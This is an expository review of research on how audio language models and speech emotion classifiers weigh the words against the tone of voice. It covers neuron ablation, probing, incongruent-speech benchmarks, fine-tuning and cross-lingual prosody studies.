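Switching off the anger neurons makes the model miss much more anger but hardly affects its recognition of sadness, and switching off the same number of random neurons does almost nothing. The selected neurons therefore contribute to the decision, but they don't fully explain it. On IEMOCAP, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B identified 48.4% of the emotions, and switching off the matching neurons lowered this by 13.5 points. Its accuracy was still well above the 20% expected from guessing.

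Selecting more neurons had stronger effects but also disrupted the other emotions more. The neurons were concentrated in the first layer, layers 6 to 8 and layers 19 to 22 of the language model's 28 layers. Many of those found on one corpus also worked on another, though the neurons for "neutral" did so least reliably. The neurons therefore probably don't respond only to IEMOCAP's repeated lines.

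### Changed answers and better recognition

A model that answers "angry" more often gets more angry recordings right, even if it is no better at recognizing anger. Amplifying the anger neurons could therefore raise accuracy on those recordings just by biasing the model toward that answer. The small gains for other emotions after switching neurons off fit this explanation, because a model that rarely answers "angry" also rarely mistakes sad recordings for angry ones.

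Zhao and colleagues' attempts to improve recognition without knowing the correct emotion also support this. Amplifying the neurons for all five emotions together, at the strongest setting, raised Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on IEMOCAP from 59.5% to 61.6% but lowered Kimi-Audio's from 64.6% to 60.7%. Amplifying the neurons for the emotion the model initially predicted brought no consistent gain either. If the neurons detected cues in the recording that otherwise had too little effect on the model's answer, amplifying them should have helped more reliably.

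### Neurons for an emotion, from any source

These results don't show whether the neurons respond to words or to the voice. A sadness neuron might activate when someone mentions a funeral, when a voice trembles, or in both cases. The recordings in all three corpora contain both kinds of cue, and the experiments never vary one without the other.

A follow-up suggests that many of the neurons are not tied to one kind of cue. In *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion-sensitive neurons in three models that accept both sound and images. They selected one set using speech from MSP-Podcast and another using photographs of faces, then tested the models on both speech and faces with each set switched off. The table shows the change in accuracy on speech for the matching emotion.

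| Model | Neurons found from speech | Neurons found from faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B-it | −14.9 | −8.5 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −5.3 | −4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −11.7 | −7.3 |

Neurons found from silent photographs had more than half the effect of those found from speech, and neurons found from speech lowered the recognition of facial expressions by 5 to 18 points. Photographs contain neither prosody nor spoken words, so these neurons must partly represent the emotion itself, after the model has combined its evidence. According to the study, neurons in late layers may also take part in choosing the answer. Such neurons are a poor place to look for the difference between words and voice, because the model may already have combined the two there.

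Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, also kept the words constant, but studied speech production. They asked audio language models to repeat recordings in a different emotion. They selected neurons only from successful attempts, in which a separate classifier detected the requested emotion and the word error rate was at most 15%. Amplifying these neurons made the requested emotion easier to hear, and listeners preferred the resulting speech in 62% of comparisons on average. The words could not explain the difference between an angry and a sad version of the same sentence. However, the request has to name the emotion, so the neurons may respond to the word "angry" in the instruction. They also control how a model speaks, and recognising emotion in someone else's speech may involve different neurons.

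The selection also depends heavily on the recordings. In *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026) selected neurons separately for eight languages and measured the overlap between sets as the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons in the two sets combined. The overlap was mostly below 0.10, which for two sets of 100 neurons would mean at most 18 in common. Random sets of the same relative size would have an overlap of about 0.0025, so there is a common core, but most of the neurons differ. Each language came from a single corpus, so the differences may reflect acting style or recording conditions as much as language. A neuron labelled "anger" from one corpus may therefore respond partly to how that corpus was made.

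### The same words in different voices

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, come closer to isolating the voice. They tested four audio language models on CREMA-D and VESUS, two corpora that let them compare the same or nearly the same words spoken with different emotions. Any difference in a model's internal states must then come from something other than the words. They traced information about emotion from the encoder to the answer.

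The first step was to train probes on the vectors that enter the language model. For the three models with Whisper-type encoders, these probes identified the emotion in 69% to 72% of VESUS recordings and at least 79% of the CREMA-D recordings that allowed a fair test. The fourth model, Phi-4-multimodal, had lost much of the information about emotion before it reached the language model.

The next test used the logit lens, which applies the language model's own output step to its intermediate states as if they were final. This shows which emotion word the model would output at each layer. In late layers, it was usually the correct word, except in Phi-4-multimodal and in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on VESUS.

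Finally, they measured how much the recording influenced the answer, on a scale set by two text-only conditions. In the first, the model received only the transcript. In the second, it also received a written description of the speaker's emotional state.

recovery = (recording − transcript) ÷ (transcript with description − transcript)

If the model identified 25% of the emotions from the transcript, 95% with the description and 60% from the recording, the recovery would be (60 − 25) ÷ (95 − 25), or 50%.

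| Model | CREMA-D | VESUS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 48% | 24% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 23% | 16% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 92% | 43% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | Excluded (in its training data) | 59% |

All four models use the voice to some extent, but usually less than their internal states would allow. Peng and Nuchged conclude that the main problem is using prosody rather than perceiving it. The percentages probably exaggerate the problem, since a written description nearly states the answer, while an actor's mild annoyance may be ambiguous to any listener. The gap between the late layers and the final answer is better evidence, because both come from the same recording. In Audio Flamingo 3, for example, the late states contained 1.55 of the 2 bits needed to identify one of four emotions on VESUS, but the model identified only 57% of the emotions in its answers.

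Peng and Nuchged then changed the late states directly. They computed the average difference between the states for angry and neutral recordings and added it to the state from which Qwen2.5-Omni-7B produces its answer. On CREMA-D, the model then recognised 100% of angry recordings, up from 37%. As with the amplified neurons, the change largely pushed the model towards one answer, and it also labelled some neutral recordings "angry".

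They also traced part of the signal to a property of the voice. A second network broke the states down into thousands of simpler features, and 33 to 102 of these accounted for 95% of the estimated influence on the answer. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Audio Flamingo 3, the most influential features for emotion on CREMA-D correlated with measures of sound energy at 0.51 to 0.73. This is the most direct link so far between loudness and the decisions of an audio language model, although the features may be responding to another property that changes with loudness, such as vocal tension. No feature in Phi-4-multimodal correlated above 0.29 with any of the six properties they measured.

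In fixed sentences, the words cannot indicate which emotion is being expressed, so these results do not show what the same models would do with an emotional sentence. To find out, a researcher could start with Zhao and colleagues' anger neurons, measuring how active they are when an angry voice reads a neutral sentence and when a neutral voice reads an angry one, and then switching them off in both cases. If switching them off affected the model's prediction only in the second case, the neurons would depend on the words. Researchers have already run layer-by-layer probes on speech with conflicting words and voice, but a probe can show only that the information is present.

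## Recordings in which words and voice disagree

Incongruent speech, in which the words suggest one emotion and the voice another, can show which of the two a classifier relies on more. If someone says "We got the house!" in a sad voice, the label "happy" indicates that the classifier relied more on the words, and "sad" that it relied more on the voice. A label such as "angry" matches neither and is probably a mistake.

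Each recording has one label for the voice and one for the words, and researchers can score a classifier's answers against both. Suppose software speaks happy, sad, angry and neutral sentences in each of those four emotions, equally often. A classifier that used only the words would match the word label every time and the voice label 25% of the time, when the two agree. One that used only the voice would have the opposite scores. Random guessing would score 25% on both, so researchers need the word score to tell whether a classifier with a 25% voice score is following the words or guessing.

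Researchers have used recordings in which words and voice disagree mainly to test audio language models, whose answers usually match the words. There is less evidence on dedicated emotion classifiers, which consist of a speech encoder and an output layer trained on emotion labels, and the results are more mixed.

### Emotional sentences in the wrong voice

The 2025 study *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* uses this four-by-four design. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote 104 sentences. Some name an emotion ("I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!"), some only imply one ("I can't stop smiling after our date last night"), and the rest are neutral. Three speech synthesis systems spoke every sentence in angry, happy, neutral and sad voices, copying the tone from about 30 seconds of acted speech. The resulting 1,248 clips make up the EMIS dataset.

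The researchers told four audio language models in the prompt to use only the tone of voice, to ignore the meaning of the words and not to transcribe. For comparison, they also ran emotion2vec, a dedicated emotion classifier. The table shows the results for clips made with the synthesis system F5-TTS. The first number in each cell is the percentage of answers that matched the voice, and the second is the percentage that matched the words.

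| Model (2025 results) | Emotion named | Emotion implied | Neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2 | 25.6 / 95.5 | 25.0 / 89.7 | 29.8 / 10.5 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 26.2 / 98.7 | 31.4 / 82.6 | 38.4 / 86.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 26.2 / 98.7 | 29.4 / 75.6 | 26.9 / 9.6 |
| SALMONN | 26.9 / 80.9 | 33.3 / 23.7 | 26.9 / 92.3 |
| emotion2vec (dedicated) | 48.0 / 31.4 | 46.1 / 33.3 | 50.0 / 8.6 |

When the sentence named an emotion, the audio language models behaved almost exactly like a classifier that uses only the words. Audio Flamingo 3's answers matched the words in 100% of such clips made with another synthesis system, StyleTTS2, and matched the voice in 25.0%.

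The study also pooled the four models' answers and measured how strongly they depended on each label, using Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² ÷ (n · (k − 1)))

Here χ² measures how far the counts of answers depart from those expected if the answers were unrelated to the label, n is the number of answers, and k is the number of emotions. V ranges from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.08 for the voice and 0.65 for the words.

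DeSTA2 and Qwen2-Audio seldom identified the emotion in the voice even when the words were neutral, so competition from emotional words is only part of the problem. They also seldom called these clips neutral, so they were not following the words.

Synthetic voices may express emotion too weakly for a fair test. Forty human listeners identified the intended emotion in 70.8% of real recordings, compared with 62.0% of F5-TTS clips, 58.1% of CosyVoice2 clips and 39.4% of StyleTTS2 clips. The StyleTTS2 results are therefore poor evidence that a model ignores the voice. The F5-TTS results are much better evidence because listeners identified the emotion in most clips. On the F5-TTS clips, emotion2vec matched the voice about twice as often as guessing would.

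### Neutral words, sarcasm and laughter

The benchmark LISTEN, from *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025), uses human recordings instead. It has 7,939 multiple-choice questions in four conditions:

- **Neutral words:** acted speech from corpora such as CREMA-D and RAVDESS, with fixed sentences.
- **Matching cues:** recordings from corpora such as IEMOCAP and MELD, where words and voice supposedly express the same emotion.
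- **Conflicting cues:** sarcastic clips from television shows, taken from the corpus MUStARD++.
- **No words:** laughs, sighs and similar sounds from IEMOCAP.

Five audio language models classified emotion from the transcript, the sound, or both. The table gives the accuracy of two of them in percent and the score for always choosing the most frequent label.

| Condition | Most frequent label | Gemini 2.5 Pro, sound | Gemini 2.5 Pro, both | Qwen3-Omni-30B, sound | Qwen3-Omni-30B, both |
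|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | 16.9 | 34.9 | 41.7 | 29.3 | 25.3 |
| Matching cues | 26.5 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 42.4 | 43.1 |
| Conflicting cues | 39.0 | 36.9 | 42.6 | 37.4 | 39.1 |
| No words | 32.6 | 15.7 | – | 21.0 | – |

The neutral sentences provide the clearest evidence. Their transcripts contain no information about the emotion, so adding them to the sound should make no difference. But Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's score fell from 34.0% to 19.8% when the transcript was added. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score improved, though both models labelled recordings "neutral" far too often.

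The results for sarcasm are harder to interpret. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, given both sound and transcript, clearly beat the 39.0% that one would get by always choosing the most frequent label, and the condition has only 381 questions in all. The researchers also calculated how often each model would be right by luck, given its favourite answers:

expected accuracy = Σ pᵢqᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the model's answers that name emotion i, and qᵢ is the share of clips with that label. A model that answered "ridicule" 60% of the time and "frustration" 40% of the time, when 40% and 20% of the clips had those labels, would be right 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 32% of the time without using the recordings at all. For Gemini 2.5 Pro with sound and transcript, the expected accuracy was 23.3% and the actual accuracy 42.6%, so its answers did depend on the input.

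When given sound, the models mostly answered "ridicule" or "frustration", whatever the specific emotion. If they had relied on literal meaning, we would expect them to label sarcastic compliments as happy. They apparently recognised sarcasm but not the feeling behind it. They may have recognised the sarcasm from the words, because many sitcom lines are recognisably sarcastic in writing.

LISTEN's labels are also open to dispute. In *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026) point out that the matching condition uses one label for both voice and words, although the original annotators had often heard the voice. As a result, the answer marked correct for the words "Somebody please call 911" is "happiness". When they had the text model Qwen3-32B judge the sentiment of 651 transcripts, its judgments matched LISTEN's labels on only 36.9%. Qwen3-32B makes mistakes,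 but examples like the 911 sentence suggest that LISTEN's text-only scores in the matching condition underestimate how well the models read emotion.

### Separate answers for voice and words

A model that can give only one answer cannot show that a recording's voice and words disagree. Chen, Ho and colleagues therefore asked for two answers, the emotion in the voice and the sentiment of the words. Their corpus, CREMA-ASIS, combines five vocal emotions (happy, neutral, angry, disgusted and sad) with positive, neutral and negative sentences from Reddit comments. They generated the speech with the synthesis system IndexTTS2, which copied voice and tone from the actors of CREMA-D. The corpus has 77,559 clips, including 5,879 test clips with the voices of actors who do not appear in the training data.

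A clip counts as a conflict if it pairs a happy voice with negative words, or an angry, disgusted or sad voice with positive words, such as "Wow, you're a genius" or "I am fine". The table gives recall in 2026 for some of these combinations. A clip was counted as correct only if both answers were right.

| Voice | Words | Qwen2-Audio | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 | GPT-audio-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
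| Angry | Negative | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Angry | Neutral | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Angry | Positive | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Happy | Positive | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Happy | Negative | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Sad | Negative | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Sad | Positive | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Disgusted | Negative | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Disgusted | Positive | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

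Recall is near zero for most conflicts between words and voice. But the models could hardly recognise disgust even when the words fitted it, so conflict cannot be the main cause of their low recall for that emotion. Anger is more informative because Qwen2-Audio recognised 88% of angry voices when the words were negative but only 2% when they were positive.

Even the 88% may have little to do with the voice. Qwen2-Audio's precision for "angry voice, negative words" was only 0.21, so it must have given this answer about 2,300 times, in a test set with 2,153 negative sentences. The model therefore seems to have called the voice angry for most negative sentences, however the speaker sounded.

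Both answers had to be right, and the four models misjudged the voice more often than the words. Scored separately, they correctly judged the sentiment of the words in 67% to 78% of clips, but the emotion in the voice in only 17% to 43%. GPT-audio-mini had the lowest voice score, but it failed to process 928 clips, which Chen, Ho and colleagues counted as errors.

To check the synthetic voices, three people judged the vocal emotion in 150 clips. Their majority vote matched the intended emotion in 64.6% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. Two of the three were authors of the study, though they did not see the labels. As in the original CREMA-D recordings, disgust was hard to recognise, and people often mistook weakly expressed emotions for neutral.

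In three of the models, information about the voice became less accessible to probes between the speech encoder and the last layer of the language model. At the encoder's output, a linear probe identified the vocal emotion in about 75% of clips. By the last layer, this had fallen to about 67% in Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 and 59% in Qwen2-Audio, while the accuracy of probes for sentiment rose above 85% in the deeper layers.

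Qwen2-Audio itself named the vocal emotion correctly in 35.6% of clips, far less often than the probe, so most of the shortfall seems to arise between its internal states and its answer. Peng and Nuchged found the same pattern in recordings with fixed sentences. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on tens of thousands of these labelled clips, whereas the models had only the prompt.

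### Conflict in ordinary recordings

Synthetic conflicts may be more extreme than those in everyday speech. Jing and Laban therefore looked for conflict in three existing corpora: eNTERFACE'05, whose actors speak sentences written for particular emotions, MELD, and the online opinion videos of CMU-MOSEI. They measured the conflict in each recording as follows:

1. A dictionary rates English words for valence, arousal and dominance from −1 to 1. The average rating of the words in the transcript gives one point in three-dimensional space.
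2. A wav2vec 2.0 classifier trained on podcasts predicts the same three values from the sound, which gives a second point.
3. The distance between the two points, d, measures how far words and voice disagree.
4. A mixture model converts d into a probability of conflict.

The mixture model assumes that the distances come from two overlapping bell curves, one for congruent and one for conflicting recordings. It estimates each curve's mean μ, its standard deviation σ and its share π of the recordings. The probability of conflict is then

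p = π₂N(d; μ₂, σ₂) ÷ [π₁N(d; μ₁, σ₁) + π₂N(d; μ₂, σ₂)]

where N is the height of a curve at d, and curve 2 is the one with the larger mean.

In an invented example, a woman says "Lovely, you fixed it" through clenched teeth. Her words score 0.6 for valence, 0.1 for arousal and 0.2 for dominance, and her voice scores −0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. The distance between the two sets of scores is √(0.7² + 0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.9. If 60% of recordings belong to a congruent curve with mean 0.5 and 40% to a conflicting curve with mean 1.1, both with a standard deviation of 0.2, the curves' relative heights at 0.9 are 0.135 and 0.607. The probability that the recording is conflicting is then p = 0.4 × 0.607 ÷ (0.6 × 0.135 + 0.4 × 0.607), or about 0.75. At a distance of 0.6, it would be only 0.03.

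The scores agreed fairly well with two human raters' judgements of whether words and voice conflicted. The rank correlation was 0.65 on eNTERFACE'05, 0.58 on MELD and 0.62 on CMU-MOSEI.

The audio language models made more errors on conflicting recordings. Given the sound, a transcript and a detailed prompt, GPT-audio correctly classified 94.4% of the congruent test recordings in eNTERFACE'05 and 85.1% of the conflicting ones. For Qwen2-Audio, the figures were 69.9% and 53.2%.

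After controlling for emotion, recording length and other factors, Jing and Laban found that an increase of one standard deviation in the conflict score multiplied the odds of error for GPT-audio (accessed in June 2026) by 1.25 on eNTERFACE'05, 1.20 on CMU-MOSEI and 1.15 on MELD. An odds ratio of 1.2 would raise an error rate of 30% to about 34%, so these effects are modest.

Jing and Laban also trained three conventional classifiers on the six numbers that make up the two points. These classifiers were 85% to 96% accurate on eNTERFACE'05 and did better when words and voice conflicted than when they agreed. Jing and Laban see this as consistent with a weakness in how audio language models combine words and voice, but they caution that the conventional classifiers had been trained on labels and the language models had not.

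A sentence in eNTERFACE'05 always gets the same three text ratings, so a trained classifier can use them to identify the sentence and look up its emotion. A voice that conflicts with the words may therefore not affect its answer. The classifier also receives six numbers rather than sound, so its results do not show how an ordinary speech emotion classifier would handle the same recordings.

The results also do not show that words outweighed the voice in the audio language models. In eNTERFACE'05, the sentence indicates the correct answer, and conflict between words and voice did not increase GPT-audio's errors when it received only the transcript. Conflict did increase its errors when it received the sound, which suggests that the voice sometimes led the model to a wrong answer. On MELD and CMU-MOSEI, the effect of conflict did not differ significantly with and without sound, so part of it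 may reflect transcripts that are hard to judge.

The effect is also fragile outside eNTERFACE'05. On MELD and CMU-MOSEI, it was statistically significant only for GPT-audio, not for Qwen2.5-Omni or GLM-4-Voice. On MELD, it disappeared when Jing and Laban used a different model to rate the voice. The original rating model comes from Wagner and colleagues, whose best classifier also responds to words when it predicts valence, as the experiments with neutral synthetic speech showed. If the rating model does the same, the "voice" point will move towards the words and hide some of the conflict.

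### Dedicated emotion classifiers

On EMIS, emotion2vec's label matched the emotion in the voice for about half of the clips, far more often than any audio language model's did. But the researchers had fine-tuned it on ESD, the acted corpus that supplied the emotional voices for the synthesized clips. The speakers in ESD read the same sentences in every emotion, so the classifier could not have learned to use the words. A classifier fine-tuned on podcasts might give a different result, since it can learn to predict valence from the words.

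Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict*, trained dedicated classifiers on a mixture of six corpora, including IEMOCAP and MELD, where words do predict the label. They tested the classifiers on TWIN-SER, which has 378 synthetic clips in Chinese and English. A language model invented a situation for each clip, such as a soldier saying "Mom, Dad I love you" with fear in his voice before a suicide mission. Twelve people checked the clips and discarded any whose tone was weak or ambiguous, which addresses the worry about synthetic voices better than EMIS or CREMA-ASIS does.

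All the standard systems did badly on TWIN-SER. Peng, Huang and colleagues emphasise that a HuBERT classifier fell from 80.1% on ESD to 32.9% on TWIN-SER. But ESD was part of its training data, so much of the drop could come from the change of corpus. Emo-Emilia is a better comparison because it was as new to the classifiers as TWIN-SER, has the same number of emotions and contains no deliberate conflicts between words and voice.

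| System (September 2026 results) | Emo-Emilia | TWIN-SER |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT classifier | 34.4% | 32.9% |
| WavLM classifier | 35.6% | 34.2% |
| Whisper classifier | 50.5% | 47.3% |
| emotion2vec classifier | 52.8% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 69.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 70.6% | 34.7% |

The HuBERT, WavLM and Whisper classifiers did almost equally well on both sets, whereas the two audio language models lost about half their accuracy. One would expect this if the language models relied on words and the dedicated classifiers mostly did not. The emotion2vec classifier is an exception, as it lost 21 points.

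This comparison is only indirect, because the two sets differ in more than whether words and voice disagree, and a classifier that already scores poorly cannot drop much further. Peng, Huang and colleagues also labelled the emotion of each text but did not report how often the systems gave that emotion as their answer, so it is unclear whether the wrong answers followed the words. A classifier built on MingTok-Audio, a representation designed for reproducing sound, reached only 29.2% on TWIN-SER. The researchers say it cannot use the meaning of words, so a classifier can score low on these clips without relying on the words.

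The Whisper classifier's relatively high score is also surprising. Peng, Huang and colleagues expected encoders trained with text to follow the literal meaning, but this one did better than HuBERT and WavLM when the words and voice conflicted. Its encoder evidently keeps enough information about the voice for an output layer to use.

### Written transcripts and the wording of the prompt

Audio language models may favour words because they give too much weight to what the speaker says, or because they rely more on written text than on sound. EMIS provides no transcript, so it tests only the first explanation. LISTEN's questions with both transcript and sound do not separate the two.

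Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, isolated the second by leaving emotion out. A speaker says "three cats", for example, while the written transcript says "five cats", and the model must report the number it hears. The dataset has 57,602 such conflicts in eight languages. Its score is the text dominance ratio:

text dominance = answers following the text ÷ (answers following the text + answers following the sound)

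The ratio was 16.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 23.2% for GPT-4o, 48.8% for Ultravox and 63.2% for Qwen2-Audio, although the prompt told the models to answer from what they heard. When Billa replaced the sound with an automatic transcript, so that the conflict was between two texts, Gemini and GPT-4o followed the wrong text in only 1.6% and 0.9% of cases. Both models could follow the instruction, but they did so less reliably when the trustworthy source was a recording.

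Gemini's ratio depended heavily on the prompt. In English and Japanese, it was 19.0% when the prompt warned that the transcript might contain errors, 3.8% when the prompt called the transcript deliberately corrupted, and 33% when the model had to transcribe the speech before answering. A test of emotion recognition that asks for a transcript first could therefore exaggerate a model's reliance on words.

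A model's score can therefore change with the prompt, and the EMIS study used a single prompt for all four models. Prompt sensitivity doesn't explain away the EMIS results, though, because that prompt included instructions to ignore the words and not to transcribe them.

In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (October 2026), Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues paired voices with written text that contradicted them, such as an angry voice with a cheerful transcript, or a woman's voice with text describing the speaker as male. They reported that the models followed the text in 78% of these conflicts on average, or 86% without the sarcastic clips. The models were mostly older ones, such as Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-multimodal.

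In Qwen2-Audio, a probe identified the speaker's gender perfectly from the vectors that enter the language model, so the model had the information it needed to reject the false claim. The researchers then blocked the tokens (units of text) in its answer from drawing on the claim in the middle layers. This reduced text dominance from 100% to 38% when the model answered in its own words. In multiple-choice questions, blocking only the direct connection between the claim and the answer had no effect, apparently because the claim had already influenced the model's representations of the question and the answer options. A repair that works in free conversation could therefore show no benefit on multiple-choice benchmarks.

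### When the words are a reasonable guide

A model that follows the words when they conflict with the voice may be making a reasonable judgement. In most recordings words and voice agree, and the words are often clearer. Suppose a sad speaker is three times as likely as a happy one to use a certain tone of voice, but a happy speaker is ten times as likely as a sad one to say the words. If the two emotions are equally common and the cues are independent, the odds are 10 to 3 in favour of "happy", a probability of about 77%, so a system that weighed the evidence perfectly would choose the emotion in the words.

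This is a serious objection to tests with subtle voices, especially because human listeners also use words to judge emotion, which is covered in the next section. It is less persuasive against EMIS and CREMA-ASIS, where the prompt was specifically about the voice, regardless of which cue is more reliable in everyday speech. A model that answers "happy" to a question about a sad-sounding voice has failed the task, even if "happy" would be a good guess about the speaker's real feelings.

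The objection does affect how to interpret low accuracy on sarcasm. Whether a remark is sarcastic often depends on context, and LISTEN presents each clip without the surrounding conversation. Even a person who heard only "That's great", spoken flatly, might not be able to tell whether the speaker was being sarcastic.

### Models from later in 2026

Most models in these experiments are open models from 2024 and 2025. Newer commercial systems also have trouble recognizing emotion from the voice, although the available tests differ in design from EMIS.

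*VocalAffectBench* (2026) tested six systems on 280 clips in August 2026. The best, Gemini 3.5 Flash, recognised 44.3% of the emotions, and OpenAI's realtime model recognised 27.9%. The six systems answered "neutral" in 761 of 1,679 decisions, and only 24.0% of those answers were correct. They identified only 15.0% of fearful clips. The bias towards "neutral" resembles the one in LISTEN, but this benchmark has no clips whose words conflict with the voice, so its results cannot show whether the text caused the bias.

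*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (September 2026) tests models on decisions that should depend on the speaker's voice, using material that includes whispering, impaired speech and sarcasm. Gemini 3.8 Live scored 0.40, gpt-realtime-2.1 scored 0.38 and Grok Voice scored 0.32. The older Gemini 2.5 native-audio model scored 0.47. The intervals for the two Gemini models overlap, so the newer model's lower score is not firm evidence of a decline, but the results give no sign that newer models have solved the problem.

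### Training models to use the voice

If the models contain information about the voice but do not use it in their answers, further training might help. In 2026, Chen, Ho and colleagues fine-tuned three models on CREMA-ASIS and some human recordings from CREMA-D and MELD by adding a small set of trainable weights. The table shows the models' accuracy in recognising emotion before and after training. For MELD, the researchers asked for the emotion without mentioning the voice.

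| Model | CREMA-ASIS | MELD | LISTEN, questions about the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 35.6% → 78.3% | 51.8% → 52.9% | 51.5% → 57.0% |
| Kimi-Audio | 42.1% → 75.2% | 34.2% → 53.6% | 51.6% → 48.1% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 42.6% → 75.1% | 51.7% → 53.2% | 60.7% → 62.0% |

Both answers were right for about 68% of CREMA-ASIS clips, up from between 21% and 32%. The word error rate for transcription stayed at about 7%. Probes also recovered more information about the voice from the later layers, and their accuracy in the last layer of Qwen2-Audio rose from 59% to 75%.

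The improvement carried over only weakly to other recordings. Kimi-Audio's large gain on MELD is an exception, but its initial score was low partly because of the required answer format, and MELD was part of the training data. On LISTEN, which was not in the training data, the changes ranged from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 5.5. The fine-tuned models also matched the intended emotion in CREMA-ASIS more often than human judges did on the sample they rated. The models may have learned how this synthesis system renders each emotion, including traces that people do not notice.

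The effect of fine-tuning seems to depend on which part of the model researchers train. In an experiment with Ultravox, Billa fine-tuned either the layer that connects the speech encoder to the language model or the language model itself. Training the connecting layer made the model follow conflicting text more often, while training the language model had the opposite effect. This supports the view that the main difficulty is in how the language model uses the sound.

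*SpeechSense* (2026) compares audio language models with dedicated classifiers trained on the same recordings, which are labelled for fine-grained attitudes. The audio language models reached F1 scores of 53% to 57%, while the classifiers, built on Whisper, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, reached 42% to 45%. Text versions of Qwen2.5-Omni reached at most 22%. Audio language models can thus learn to use the voice, and even outperform dedicated classifiers, when trained on labels that the words alone cannot predict.

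Changing the architecture is another option. Peng, Huang and colleagues combined Whisper's vectors with those of MingTok-Audio, so that one part of the system specialises in the words and the other in the sound. The combined system reached 59.4% on TWIN-SER, compared with 47.3% for Whisper alone. Just joining the two sets of vectors gave 53.7%, so much of the gain came from adding MingTok-Audio rather than from the more elaborate way of combining the two. The researchers chose some settings based on TWIN-SER results, which probably inflated the final score somewhat.

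Back-patching, which aims to give the sound more influence without any training, has produced inconsistent results. It copies a model's late internal states for the sound back into earlier layers. In *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026), it raised accuracy on the spoken content from 0.35 to 0.46 when spoken and written words conflicted. When Banerjee and colleagues tried it on 300 similar conflicts with newly synthesized speech, it corrected 14 answers and made 12 correct ones wrong. They suspect that the technique is sensitive to its settings. They also found no benefit for vocal cues.

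Other researchers teach models about prosody directly. *EmotionThinker* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to recognise properties such as pitch, energy and rhythm, then uses reinforcement learning to reward good answers and reasoning about emotion. According to the paper, reinforcement learning alone was ineffective because the original model could not perceive prosody finely enough. This seems to contradict the finding that such models represent prosody but fail to use it. Both can be true if the vectors distinguish an angry voice from a sad one but the model cannot yet describe the pitch or rhythm that makes the difference.

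*PROSODYLM* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) converts prosody into a form that a language model can process. It transcribes each sentence and then lists five numbers for every word: the average duration of its sounds, its energy, and the range, median and slope of its pitch. It also records the pauses between words. After further training on 29,900 hours of audiobooks, the language model could recognise emotion in speech without any training for that task. But the list contains no measure of voice quality, so a model that receives speech in this form has no direct way to tell a breathy voice from a tense one.

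## Tests across languages and against human listeners

Another way to prevent a classifier from relying on words is to test it in a language it was not trained on. If a classifier trained only on Chinese recordings recognises anger in German speech, it is very unlikely to be responding to the German words. The test is most reliable when the encoder was also trained only on Chinese, because an encoder pre-trained on many languages might represent words with similar meanings in similar ways.

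A failure is harder to interpret because the classifier may have relied on Chinese words, but German speakers may also express anger with a different melody, and the two corpora usually differ in more than language. *Cross-lingual and Multilingual Speech Emotion Recognition on English and French* (2018) points out that a classifier also specialises in a group of speakers, a recording situation and a type of speech, such as acted or spontaneous. *A cross-corpus study on speech emotion recognition* (Milner, Jalal and colleagues, 2022) used four English corpora with acted, elicited and natural emotions. Simply transferring a classifier from one corpus to another did not work, even though the language stayed the same.

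Differences in prosody alone can also make a model fail in another language. *Do Speech Emphasis Models Generalize across Languages and Emotions?* (2026) tested models that detect emphasis and found that they transferred well between Romance languages but much worse between Chinese and the Romance or Germanic languages. In Chinese, pitch distinguishes words as well as marking emphasis, so even a model that responded only to pitch could fail there.

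### Pitch, loudness and speech rate in three languages

Geng and colleagues used the Mandarin part of ESD (five men and five women), PAVOQUE (one German actor) and IEMOCAP. For each language, they tested whether pitch, intensity and speech rate differed between angry, happy, neutral and sad speech. The table gives the F statistic, the variance between emotions divided by the variance within them. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

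| Measure | Chinese | German | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pitch | 6.4* | 111* | 1.4 |
| Lowest pitch | 3.3* | 14.5* | 2.7 |
| Highest pitch | 4.9* | 26.1* | 1.4 |
| Variation in intensity between syllables | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Duration per syllable (Chinese) or word | 22.6* | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The variance within each emotion was about 19 times larger in the Chinese recordings than in the German ones, presumably because the Chinese recordings mix men's and women's voices, while one man recorded all the German ones. The German value of 111 therefore does not mean that Germans change their pitch more than other people.

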